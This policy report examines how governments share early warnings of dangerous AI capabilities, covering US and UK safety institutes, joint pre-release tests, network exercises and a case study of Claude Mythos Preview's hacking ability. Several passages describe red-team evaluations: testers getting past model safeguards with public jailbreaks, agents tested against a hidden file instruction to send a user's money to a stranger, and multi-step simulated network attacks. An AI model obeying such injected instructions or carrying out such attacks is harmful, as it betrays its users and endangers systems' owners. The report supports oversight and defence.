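# Sharing early warnings of dangerous AI capabilities across national governments

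## What a capability warning is and how it reaches governments

A capability warning is a notice to a government that an AI model can do something dangerous, or soon will be able to, ideally sent before the developer releases the model. The most important warnings concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. American and Chinese companies build most of these models. They usually test a new model for dangerous abilities before release, and some let a government body test it too. A few people may therefore know, weeks before everyone else, that a model can break into well-defended computer systems. Many owners of those systems live under other governments, and few laws specify which of those governments should be told.

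Governments also have no shared list of what counts as dangerous. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), an early American proposal for handling such warnings, takes its definition from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump has since revoked. The order's examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically across many targets, and evading human control through deception. Many of the experts interviewed for the proposal thought definitions like this were too vague. With a vague definition, a company that fears punishment for not reporting may report everything and overwhelm the officials who read the reports, while a company unsure whether the law protects a given report may not submit it.

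A warning gives governments and companies time to prepare for a dangerous AI capability. In the proposal, a "finder" (usually the developer) sends evidence to a "coordinator" in government, who passes serious cases to "defenders", the agencies and companies able to respond. Defenders should get as much time as possible before the public hears. Governments can use that time to judge the impact and secure weak points, AI companies can add safeguards, and firms that rent out computing power can tighten security and keep records. The design is domestic and centres on American agencies.

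A company can warn governments about a model's capabilities before training it. In *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, Belfield (2025) suggests that companies disclose the capability level they expect, and whether it approaches a risk threshold, before a large training run begins. A government could check that forecast against the planned computing power, data and length of training, which roughly predict how capable a model will be. Belfield concedes that surprises still happen during training, so the forecast needs updating once testers have the real model.

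### How a warning differs from other reports

An incident report follows an event in which somebody was harmed or nearly harmed. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes incident reporting as reactive, one-way and usually a legal duty, and information sharing as continuous, mutual and dependent on trust. One of its examples of sharing is a developer briefing an agency on a new capability. The Forum's members would bear any reporting duties, which gives them a reason to prefer voluntary channels, but the distinction is still sound. A law that requires only incident reports lets a company withhold the knowledge that its model can break into hospitals if nobody has yet used it to do so. The EU's "serious incident" and California's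 "critical safety incident" are legal categories for events, each with its own reporting deadline.

A software vulnerability report concerns one flaw in one product. It goes to the product's maker, who fixes the flaw, and that is more or less the end of it. A capability is closer to a supply of such flaws. In two British government pilots, officials used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities across 548 code repositories, according to Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament by the UK's AI minister. Each of the 1,352 could have been the subject of an ordinary vulnerability report. That a model could find them at such a rate is the matter for a capability warning, and no patch to any one product removes it. (Confusingly, the Forum also uses "vulnerabilities" for weaknesses in AI models themselves, such as jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting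 round a model's safeguards. It lists "capabilities of concern" separately.)

Companies also publish safety documents when they release a model, but they leave some details out because attackers can read them too. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised public transparency except where it would raise risk or expose commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit. They said the withheld detail should go to "trusted actors, including their respective home governments or appointed body", a commitment that Belfield examines. A home government is the government of the country where the developer is based. "Trusted actors" could include others, but the commitment states no duty to an affected country, one whose people or systems the capability could harm.

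### What a warning can contain

At a minimum, a developer can tell a government only what a model can do and when it is due, for example that a model due next month can break into hospital networks. That is enough for a health ministry to bring forward software updates and put its response team on call, but not to know which systems to fix or whether to believe the claim. If the information leaks, competitors learn how far along the company is, and attackers learn that a model can do this.

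Test scores let the recipient compare the new model with earlier ones and decide how worried to be. They also give competitors a better idea of the company's progress, so companies may treat even expected capability levels as commercially sensitive.

A score means little without the test method, which includes the tasks, the tools the model had, and how much help the testers gave it. A government that has the method can judge whether the result would hold outside the laboratory and run the same test on other companies' models. But a leaked method could also help an attacker get more out of a weaker model, because it may describe how to use extra software or further training to draw out abilities that a model does not show by default.

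Testers can give more detail by including worked examples of misuse, such as the exact steps the model took to break into a hospital's records system. Defenders can use those steps to close the holes and watch their networks for the same pattern. But until hospitals install the fixes, anyone who steals a file containing them can carry out the attack without the model.

With access to the model itself, a government can ask its own questions about its own software. The American testing body, CAISI, often receives versions with safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses it, and its agreements allow testing in classified settings. The harm from a leak depends on the access arrangement, because a company can shut down a stolen account on its own servers but cannot recall a stolen copy of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

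The higher rungs of this ladder do not always provide everything the lower ones do. In 2023 Mulani and Whittlestone argued in *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK* that access to a model does not replace a written report. The company may have run tests that officials lack the skill to run, using a model does not reveal everything about it, and a report can arrive before training has finished. They wanted reports at least a month before training and again a month before release, if possible.

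They also worried about leaks, and proposed that sender and recipient agree handling rules in advance, perhaps modelled on the Traffic Light Protocol. Under that protocol, which cybersecurity teams use routinely, the sender marks information with a colour that shows how widely the recipient may share it. Red information must stay with the individuals who receive it, so a red warning to one government does not directly help others. But with a looser marking, a company that expects its results to be passed on may share less, or avoid running tests that might reveal something awkward.

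### Who receives warnings, and who can demand them

Four public bodies come up repeatedly in this subject, and only one has clear legal power to make a frontier developer hand over information about a model.

AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, is a directorate of the British science ministry with more than 100 technical specialists. It "has no legal power to compel companies to share models" (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026) and relies on their goodwill. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reached the same view in November 2026. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), adds that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access before release nor disclosure of incidents, and that most of the leading developers are outside British jurisdiction.

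In October 2026 the government sought something firmer by proposing an addition to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was still before Parliament at the end of November. In a critical commentary, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) interprets the clause as a power to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world, with sanctions for refusal. A developer would fall under the law as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company relied on its model. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a more modest aim of learning how AI-related security incidents happen and preventing repeats, with the detail left to later regulations. Even on Smith's interpretation, the government would have to enforce the power against companies with few people or assets in Britain.

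The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST in the Department of Commerce, also relies on developers to bring it their models voluntarily, according to NIST. In 2026 it became CAISSI, but NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still describes voluntary agreements. A presidential order asks companies to show the government powerful models before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The testing framework that followed in August is also voluntary, and the White House did not publish it when it was finished, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

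The center's independence and openness are also in doubt. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that the center's officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) reports that the center has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Foreign governments that used to read this research can now see it only if they are among those who receive it privately.

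The AI Office, part of the European Commission, is the body that can compel companies to cooperate. Articles 91 and 92 of the EU's AI Act allow the Commission to demand documents and information from companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based, and to evaluate the models itself. It can fine companies that refuse. These powers are for checking compliance with the Act, so most of them don't apply to a company that keeps its model out of the EU.

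ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, advises governments and coordinates between them. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, makers of digital products must notify ENISA and a national response team when attackers are actively exploiting a flaw in one of their products. ENISA cannot order an AI developer to hand over test results.

### The four routes

The shortest route for a warning is from the developer to its home government. The two share a legal system, the officials may hold security clearances, and the Seoul commitment names home governments as recipients. An American company would therefore warn CAISI first.

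A developer can also go directly to a foreign government, as American companies do when they give AISI a model to test. This depends on whether the company is willing and whether its home government allows it. The Trump administration had asked American developers not to show AISI new models before release, but withdrew the request in October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph. Narayan told Parliament that ministers had worked with the companies and the US government to "retain access". Anthropic had to choose which foreign governments to tell about Claude Mythos Preview, its 2026 model with strong hacking abilities.

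Institutes can share warnings with one another directly or through the Network, a group of nine countries and the EU formed in 2024 to link such bodies. What an institute can share depends on what it promised the developer, and sometimes on its country's law. For instance, the British bill would limit international information sharing to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes (the intelligence alliance of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), according to Telecompaper.

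Publishing a warning reaches every government at once, but it also reaches every attacker, so it suits warnings that would not help someone carry out an attack. On 29 November 2026 AISI wrote to the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, about growing risks from AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) records that Burnham asked AISI to publish the letter, which appeared the next day. AISI's message that present safety methods have "significant limitations", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), can be published safely, unlike the details of a working attack on a hospital.

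### An invented case

Suppose a company in California has trained a model and plans to start selling it in a hundred countries eight weeks from now. Suppose also that several hundred hospitals in Brazil keep their patient records in software made by a Dutch firm. This scenario is hypothetical, but the institutions are real.

In the first week, the company's own testers find that the model can break into hospital records systems. The company can delay the release or strengthen the safeguards. It can also tell CAISI, which can bring in experts from other American agencies to repeat the test, and those agencies can start checking American hospitals. Warning the Brazilian government at this stage would take little effort, because the company knows only the bare fact and could share it in a sentence. The warning would also be easy to put off, because the company might reasonably want to confirm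 the result first.

In the third week, AISI tests the model in London and gets it to break into the Dutch firm's software, step by step. AISI can brief ministers and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which can check British hospitals for the same software. AISI now has a worked example of the attack, which would be more useful to a Brazilian defender than anything except the model itself. But Brazil is not in the Network, and AISI may need the company's permission to send anything.

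One workaround is to send the Dutch firm an ordinary vulnerability report about the particular flaws. The report need not mention AI, and the resulting patch protects Brazilian hospitals that install it. The firm has no duty to notify ENISA unless attackers are already using the flaws. But the patch doesn't change what the model can do, and the model may find another way in a week later. Only someone who knows about the capability would think to keep looking for more flaws.

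If Brazil's health ministry had received even the bare fact in the third week, it would have had five weeks to list the exposed hospitals, make offline copies of their records and get overdue updates installed. The AI Office could also use those weeks to ask the company what it had found and what it planned to do before selling in Europe. The company's answers would help European hospitals, but they would help Brazilian hospitals only if somebody passed them on.

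In the eighth week the company releases the model and publishes its safety document. The ministry in Brasília learns about the hacking ability on the same day as everyone else, and from then on its hospitals depend on the company's safeguards. Keeping the model out of Brazil would not help for long, because an attacker can work from anywhere and other developers catch up. The AI Security Institute found that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision, matched the hacking skill of closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap held, the hospitals would have four to seven months after the release before an attacker could download a model with similar hacking skill.

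## Joint testing and information sharing among AI safety institutes

The American and British institutes have gone furthest in testing unreleased models together. They cooperate under a memorandum of understanding that their governments signed on 1 April 2024. According to the UK government's summary of the memorandum, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the institutes intended to develop common test methods, explore staff exchanges and run at least one joint test on a publicly available model. They also intended to share information "across the breadth of their activities", within the limits of national law and contracts. If an institute has promised a developer confidentiality in exchange for early access, it is still bound by that promise under the memorandum.

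On 29 August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that would give it access to their major new models before and after release. It planned to give both companies feedback on safety "in close collaboration with" the British institute, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The companies therefore knew that British officials would be involved, which probably made that autumn's joint tests easier to arrange.

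### The joint tests of late 2024

The first model that the US and UK AI safety institutes jointly tested before release was an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October 2024. They tested its abilities in biology, hacking, and software and AI development, as well as the strength of its safeguards. Each institute ran its own tests, but they worked together on methods and on interpreting the findings (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). They gave Anthropic their first findings before the release. Because the institutes interpreted the findings together, British and American officials were probably exchanging results on an unreleased model.

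In the hacking tests, the model worked as an agent, taking a series of steps with software tools instead of answering a single question. The testers put it in an isolated Linux environment with a task and some tools, including a command line and a program for taking apart compiled code. The model proposed a command, the environment ran it and returned the output, and the loop repeated until the model succeeded or ran out of steps. The US institute used 40 public challenges. AISI used 47, of which 32 were private to reduce the chance that the answers were in a model's training data.

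Sonnet's scores were close to those of older models, and NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* cautions that the smaller differences may be noise. The US institute tested biology with multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory work. Sonnet did clearly worse than human experts on most topics, but it beat them on questions about DNA and protein sequences when it could use bioinformatics software. The US institute got past Sonnet's safeguards in most cases with publicly available jailbreaks, and AISI could also get past them routinely.

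The institutes cautioned against reading these results as a verdict on whether the model was safe to release. They had worked with it for "a limited period" of unstated length, and expected users with more time to find better techniques and more ways around the safeguards.

OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December 2024, went through a similar joint test without the safeguards part. Experts from the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helped the US institute with the hacking tests, and two other American agencies provided experts for the biology tests. o1 did better than any older model on the American hacking challenges, solving three cryptography problems that none of the others had solved, but it did worse than the best older model on the British ones. The version the institutes received had trouble using tools, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment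 Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. The testers adapted their software to help it recover from errors, but a better-tuned version might have scored higher.

| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: public hacking challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK: apprentice-level hacking challenges | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| US: improving machine-learning models | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
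| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

Scores from the two joint tests are not directly comparable. The upgraded Sonnet scored 57% on the American machine-learning tasks in its own test, but in the later test of o1, none of the comparison models, including Sonnet, scored above 49% on the same kind of task. Presumably the testers had changed the set-up or the averages had varied by chance. A foreign government that received only the percentages could not have told which, and might have concluded that the newer models were getting worse.

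AISI did not publish its biology findings for either model, so only the American biology results are public. The public record does not show whether AISI shared its findings with the Americans.

The institutes published the Sonnet results four weeks after the model's release and the o1 results thirteen days after. The delays did little harm in 2024, because neither model was far ahead of models already on sale. But with similar delays, the hospitals in the Brazilian example would have heard from the institutes only after attackers could use the model.

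This kind of cooperation also depends on the US government wanting it. AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, but that year the Trump administration temporarily asked American developers not to show AISI their new models.

### What the Network's members agreed to

The Network grew out of the Seoul summit of May 2024, where ten countries and the EU signed the short *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), published by the UK government. The signatories wanted their institutes' methods to be compatible, and they listed steps that "may include" sharing information about models' capabilities, limitations and risks "as appropriate". The UK government's press release that day went further, saying that the cooperation "will include" sharing such information. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a think-tank paper written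 before the Network's first meeting, notes that the statement defined no specific goals or mechanisms.

The Network launched in San Francisco that November with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy had signed in Seoul but take part only through the EU. Kenya joined without having signed. China is not a member.

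In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) set out plans for research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development. The passage on testing is the most relevant to early warnings. Members planned to build common best practices, and this work "may include" joint exercises and "sharing results from domestic evaluations, as appropriate". A domestic evaluation could be a test of an unreleased model, and a member could cite this wording to justify either sharing the results or withholding them.

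The United States became the network's first chair and, at the launch, announced a separate taskforce to test AI models in areas such as nuclear, chemical and biological security and hacking. NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International Network* lists only US agencies as members of the taskforce: the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health. So when the network launched, the US government already had a domestic body for the tests most likely to produce a capability warning.

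### The joint exercises

The Network's own exercises covered less sensitive matters. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that Meta had already released. They used three public tests covering school mathematics, reading comprehension with some unanswerable questions, and general knowledge in fourteen languages. The members knew that models had largely mastered the first two, but they wanted to see whether three governments could run the same test and get the same result.

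In a joint test, Singapore at first measured a score of 89.9% on mathematics problems, while the UK measured 94.8% and the US 96.4%. The three teams met every week, exchanged code and logs, and traced the gap to two small choices: how the software picked the final answer out of the model's text, and how long the model could reason. After the fix, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. The gap was wider on reading comprehension, with 73.3 for the UK and 82.7 for the US, because the American team had spent more time on its instructions to the model. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) concludes that small differences in method can have a large effect on results.

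Differences in testing methods can make a warning hard to interpret. Suppose one institute reports that a model broke into 30% of test systems, and a second institute runs what it believes is the same test and gets 20%. Until the two compare their methods in detail, neither government knows whether the model is less dangerous than it first seemed or whether the second team gave it worse instructions. Teams that have already reconciled their methods on a harmless model could settle the question faster.

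A second exercise, in February 2025, tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the UK led it, and Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea took part, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The exercise's report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), covers languages such as Cantonese, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. It does not list the United States as a participant.

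The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents and was the largest so far. The same nine members took part, again without the United States. One half, led by Singapore, covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. An agent passed if, for example, it refused to find a fake passport, or ignored a hidden instruction in a file to send the user's money to a stranger. The agents failed more often than they passed. They passed about 40% of the time in English, and neither of the two agents averaged more than about 57% in any language, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. The members also had other AI models grade the agents' behaviour. These models disagreed with human graders in roughly a quarter of cases, usually because the models were too lenient.

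The other half, led by AISI, was about hacking. The UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open models on public challenges and varied the settings one at a time. Raising the randomness of the model's output made one model less accurate and hardly affected the other. Doubling the amount of text the agents could use per attempt produced almost no extra successes. Faults in the test environment turned up in 13% to 40% of the tasks the models failed, so the scores may have been too low. An institute that overlooked such faults could fail to recognize a dangerous model.

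*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) states that the participants were interested mainly in method, not in test results or the models' capabilities, so the results were not meant as a warning. They also could not have been used as one, because the paper identifies the models only by the letters A to F, and readers cannot tell which product helped with fraud.

American officials continued to attend the Network's meetings. The Australian Department of Industry lists the United States among those at the July 2025 meeting, and CAISI hosted the next one in San Diego that December.

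### The new name and the best-practice document

In San Diego the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety". The UK became Network Coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the Network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The membership stayed the same, and the work stayed largely the same because the joint exercises had always been about measurement.

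In February 2026 the Network published a list of points on which members agreed, such as setting a clear objective for each test and reporting uncertainty. It also published open questions, including "What information should be shared, and what should not?" According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, members had not settled how to weigh openness about methods against the risk of misuse. The Seoul statement had listed information sharing as a possible step almost two years earlier.

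In July 2026, when the members met in Seoul, Canada's institute offered a paper on how much evaluators should disclose about their tests. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the Canadian paper as a case for maximum transparency with "selective disclosure". Evaluators would publish a test's purpose and method but withhold sensitive details, such as hacking datasets or what they had learned about jailbreaks. This is sensible advice for publication, but it leaves open whether an evaluator should privately send another government the withheld details, which are often the ones that matter in a capability warning.

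At the same time, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It is a guide for outside testers who run existing tests that software can grade. It advises them, for instance, to tune their instructions on one part of the questions (typically 70–80%) and keep the rest unseen for the final score. It also advises them to keep full logs and record whether the model's safeguards were on.

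But the guide leaves out most of the tests that a serious warning would depend on: tests of agents, attempts to break safeguards, assessments that need an expert, and studies of how much a model helps a person carry out a task. It also does not cover how to interpret results. The members plan to cover agents next.

### No provision for unreleased results

None of these documents requires a government to pass on test results for an unreleased model or sets out a procedure for doing so. The US–UK memorandum and the Network's mission statement are broad enough to permit such sharing, but they do not specify which findings would call for a warning, how quickly it should be sent, or what the recipient may do with it. The best-practice document covers how to run tests but not how to share the results with other governments.

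Institutes can still warn each other informally, and some may have done so. The two joint tests of 2024 show that governments can share results before a model's release when both institutes have access to the model and the developer has agreed. Without that access, Japan or Kenya would depend on someone choosing to tell them.

### Why institutes hold results back

The most immediate obstacle is getting developers' consent. Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, point out that companies may be less willing to sign voluntary testing agreements if they know that an institute will share the results more widely. This is a serious threat to AISI and CAISI, which depend on companies' goodwill. An institute that shared one result against a developer's wishes could lose access to that developer's next model. But sharing also benefits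 developers, because institutes that trust one another's results do not need to repeat the same tests, and Adan and colleagues list less duplication among the benefits. A company might well agree to share a short finding but not the full file.

Governments have their own reasons to withhold information. A test for hacking or weapons knowledge may involve classified information, and the techniques that testers use to draw out a model's abilities could help a rival build a stronger system. Adan and colleagues suggest that institutes might share their methods for testing national-security risks only with countries that already exchange intelligence, and also propose tiers of membership.

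The institutes also differ in their legal powers. *AI Safety Institutes*, a 2024 commentary on the OECD's AI policy site, notes that such differences can hinder sharing. A developer might let CAISI share a worrying result with AISI, which cannot fine the developer, but not with the AI Office, which can. The AI Office could still question the developer directly, but it would first have to know there was something to ask about.

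The commentary also points to unequal technical capacity. Institutes compete for staff with much richer AI companies, and AISI opened an office in San Francisco partly to be near them, which few other members can match. In the third joint exercise, only three of the nine participants ran the hacking tests, while Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped to analyse the transcripts. A government that cannot repeat a test has to take the result on trust. Limited capacity is a good reason to withhold detailed methods from a recipient that could not use or protect them, but a weak reason to withhold the fact that a dangerous capability exists, because a health ministry can act on that fact without an AI laboratory.

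The Network's published documents also describe no common secure channel. Before the first meeting, Adan and colleagues urged members to work on secure protocols for exchanging technical details, and suggested that a more developed Network could have a clearing house for information. Their model was the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body against money laundering, and its role in secure exchange between national financial intelligence units. Without a shared channel or clearing house, institutes have to arrange each sensitive exchange separately. That can work between two close partners, but it is slow for ten members when a release is a few weeks away.

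The United States, home to most of the developers, has also tied its role in the Network to its national interests. In February 2026, NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) announced that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" there. Its participation was meant to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". Every government pursues its interests in such bodies, though most say so less openly. Still, the Seoul statement had based the cooperation on "openness, transparency, and reciprocity". If CAISI regards early knowledge of a model's abilities as a national advantage, the Network gives it no reason to share that knowledge with the other nine members.

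### The Five Eyes warning of June 2026

The Five Eyes countries already had the secure channels that the Network lacks, and on 22 June 2026 they issued a joint public warning about AI, *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026). Senior officials from six cyber security agencies put their names to it: CISA and the NSA from the United States, and one agency each from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. They wrote that they expected frontier models to exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months."

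The agencies addressed the statement to business leaders. They wrote that AI was making attacks faster and easier, and shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use by attackers. They advised organisations to install updates faster, disconnect systems that don't need to be online, deal with unsupported software, restrict access and rehearse their response to a breach. They also told defenders to use AI themselves, for example to find flaws sooner.

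The agencies named no model, developer or test, gave no figures and did not explain how they had arrived at "months". Reuters' *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns* (2026) called the statement "light on details" and noted that it mostly restated core security advice. Readers could not tell whether the agencies had seen alarming test results or had drawn their conclusions from the news, which had covered Anthropic's Mythos models heavily since April. The timing was also awkward because the US government had barred all foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's newest models earlier that month, according to The Straits Times' *AI cybersecurity risks* (2026). Citizens of the four allies that joined the American agencies in the warning had therefore just lost access to some of the models in question.

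The vagueness is defensible in a public document, though, because a company director does not need a model's name to decide to replace old software. The hospitals in the Brazilian example could have read the document on the same day as British hospitals and acted on every item, but they would not have learned from it which records system to fix first.

The agencies can tell one another far more in private. Their staff hold security clearances, and they have long-established systems and rules for handling each other's secrets. They can exchange the full details of an attack on a named product, a list of exposed systems, or intelligence on which hostile groups are using AI and how. The Network's members include a regulator and several research bodies, and most of their work is meant for publication. The Five Eyes statement describes the partnership as "deep and transparent" and calls sharing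 threat information critical to the members' collective security. It does not reveal whether the partners share test results on unreleased models.

They would already have a way to do this. NSA and CISA experts helped test o1 before its release in 2024, and both agencies signed the 2026 statement. CAISI could therefore pass a finding to the NSA, which could share it with its partners in Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand without going through the Network. The developer's contract might still restrict this, but secrecy and the lack of a channel would be much smaller problems.

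However, intelligence services normally need the sender's permission to pass material on, so a warning shared this way tends to stay within the five countries. Six of the Network's ten members are outside the alliance: the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. New Zealand is in the alliance but not the Network, so it may learn more about a dangerous model than those six members do.

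## Claude Mythos Preview: which governments were told

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and did not make it generally available because of its hacking ability. Every government could learn of this ability from the announcement that day, but governments differed in how much they knew beforehand and how much more they could find out afterwards.

News of the model had leaked about two weeks earlier. A misconfigured publishing system at Anthropic exposed a blog post warning of models that could exploit software flaws far faster than defenders could respond, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. Most foreign governments probably first learned of the model from this leak.

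| Date in 2026 | Who | What they received |
|---|---|---|
| Before 7 April | Senior US officials, including at CISA and CAISI | Briefings on the model's use in attack and defence |
| 7 April | About 50 selected organisations | Access to the model |
| By 11 April | Germany's cybersecurity agency | Talks with the developers, but no access |
| 13 April | The public | AISI's test results |
| 7–8 May | Chief information officers of US agencies | Briefings on defence |
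| 30–31 May | European Commission | Word that ENISA would get access |
| 2 June | About 150 more organisations in over 15 countries | An offer of access, subject to security requirements |
| 10 September | ENISA | Confirmed access to a later version, Mythos 5 |

### Project Glasswing and the briefings in Washington

The selected organisations belonged to Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving defenders the model before attackers had anything comparable. Anthropic named Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation among the members. They would use the model to find and fix flaws in their own products and in the open-source software that much of the internet runs on. Anthropic had already used it to find thousands of serious flaws, including one in OpenBSD, an operating system designed for security, that had gone unnoticed for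 27 years.

An Anthropic official told Nextgov/FCW that the company briefed senior American officials before it gave the model to any outside organisation (*Anthropic’s Glasswing initiative raises questions for US cyber operations*, 2026). The briefings covered both attack and defence, and CISA and CAISI took part. Fortune (2026), citing Axios, reported that Anthropic also privately warned top officials about large-scale cyberattacks. Anthropic offered to help the government evaluate the model, but Platformer wrote that it was unclear whether officials had accepted. At the time, Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court over being designated a supply-chain risk.

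The NSA got access to the model itself, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*. The agency both protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones. Morgan Adamski, a former executive director of US Cyber Command, told Nextgov/FCW to expect a debate inside the government, because a flaw that American spies exploit abroad may also exist in American infrastructure. The same flaw may exist in an ally's infrastructure, but the ally would have no part in that debate.

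The warning took time to spread even within the United States. Heise's *Anthropic* reports that American authorities quickly called in the heads of the most important banks. But Anthropic held its sessions for federal chief information officers, who run the agencies' computer systems, on 7 and 8 May, a month after the announcement. Washington Technology's *Anthropic held cyberthreat briefings with agency CIOs last month* (2026) reports that the House Homeland Security Committee had its briefing in mid-May.

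### AISI's test

Other governments had good reason to want an independent check, because the announcement also advertised Anthropic's product. The security expert Bruce Schneier called the launch "very much a PR play", though he agreed with those alarmed by its implications. According to The Next Web, Stanislav Fort, founder of the security company AISLE, showed that eight much smaller models could detect one of the flaws whose discovery Anthropic had presented as a breakthrough.

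AISI published its results on 13 April in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. One of the two kinds of test it used was capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

Each of these challenges tests a narrow set of skills, while a real attack can take dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to attack, from initial reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts, the first model to do so, and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview was still improving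 when it reached AISI's limit on how much text it could process per attempt, so an attacker who let it process more text might get further.

Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which includes industrial control equipment. It got stuck in the part with ordinary office computers, so the failure reveals little about its ability to attack a power station's controls.

Three successes in ten is a rough measure, since a standard statistical calculation puts the plausible range for the true success rate at about 7% to 65%. But a 30% rate would be worrying enough, because an attacker with five independent attempts would succeed at least once about 83% of the time.

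On a real network, however, a failed attempt might raise the alarm. AISI's simulations had no active defenders or defensive software, and they did not penalize the model for actions that would normally trigger an alert. AISI also gave the model network access at the start. It concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company systems once inside the network, but AISI could not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

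The April figures soon went out of date. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten when AISI tested it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten, which matched the April result. AISI noted that a model can become notably more capable without a new release. A government that relied on the April results might have concluded that its industrial systems were safer than they were.

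### Germany, the rest of Europe and beyond

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) was in contact with Anthropic within days of the announcement. Its president, Claudia Plattner, said on 11 April that the agency had not been able to test the model but had learned about how it worked from personal discussions with the developers. She expected "upheavals" in how organisations deal with software flaws, according to dpa's *Germany’s cyber agency alarmed by AI tool from the US* (2026).

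POLITICO asked officials from eight national cybersecurity agencies, and only Germany's BSI confirmed that it had opened talks with Anthropic about Mythos, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, declined to say whether it was in contact with Anthropic. The AI Office had regular discussions with Anthropic under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, but the Commission did not say whether these covered Mythos. Heise describes European authorities as relying on the media and, at best, conversations with American colleagues for information.

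Less is known about what governments outside Europe and the United States learned. The organisations Anthropic invited in June came from more than 15 countries, but Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) does not name them. The countries may have included Japan, India, Canada or Australia. Most of the organisations provided critical infrastructure, and many maintained widely used software, so their governments were not necessarily briefed. The NSA could also have briefed Canada and Australia through the Five Eyes, but such a briefing would probably have stayed secret.

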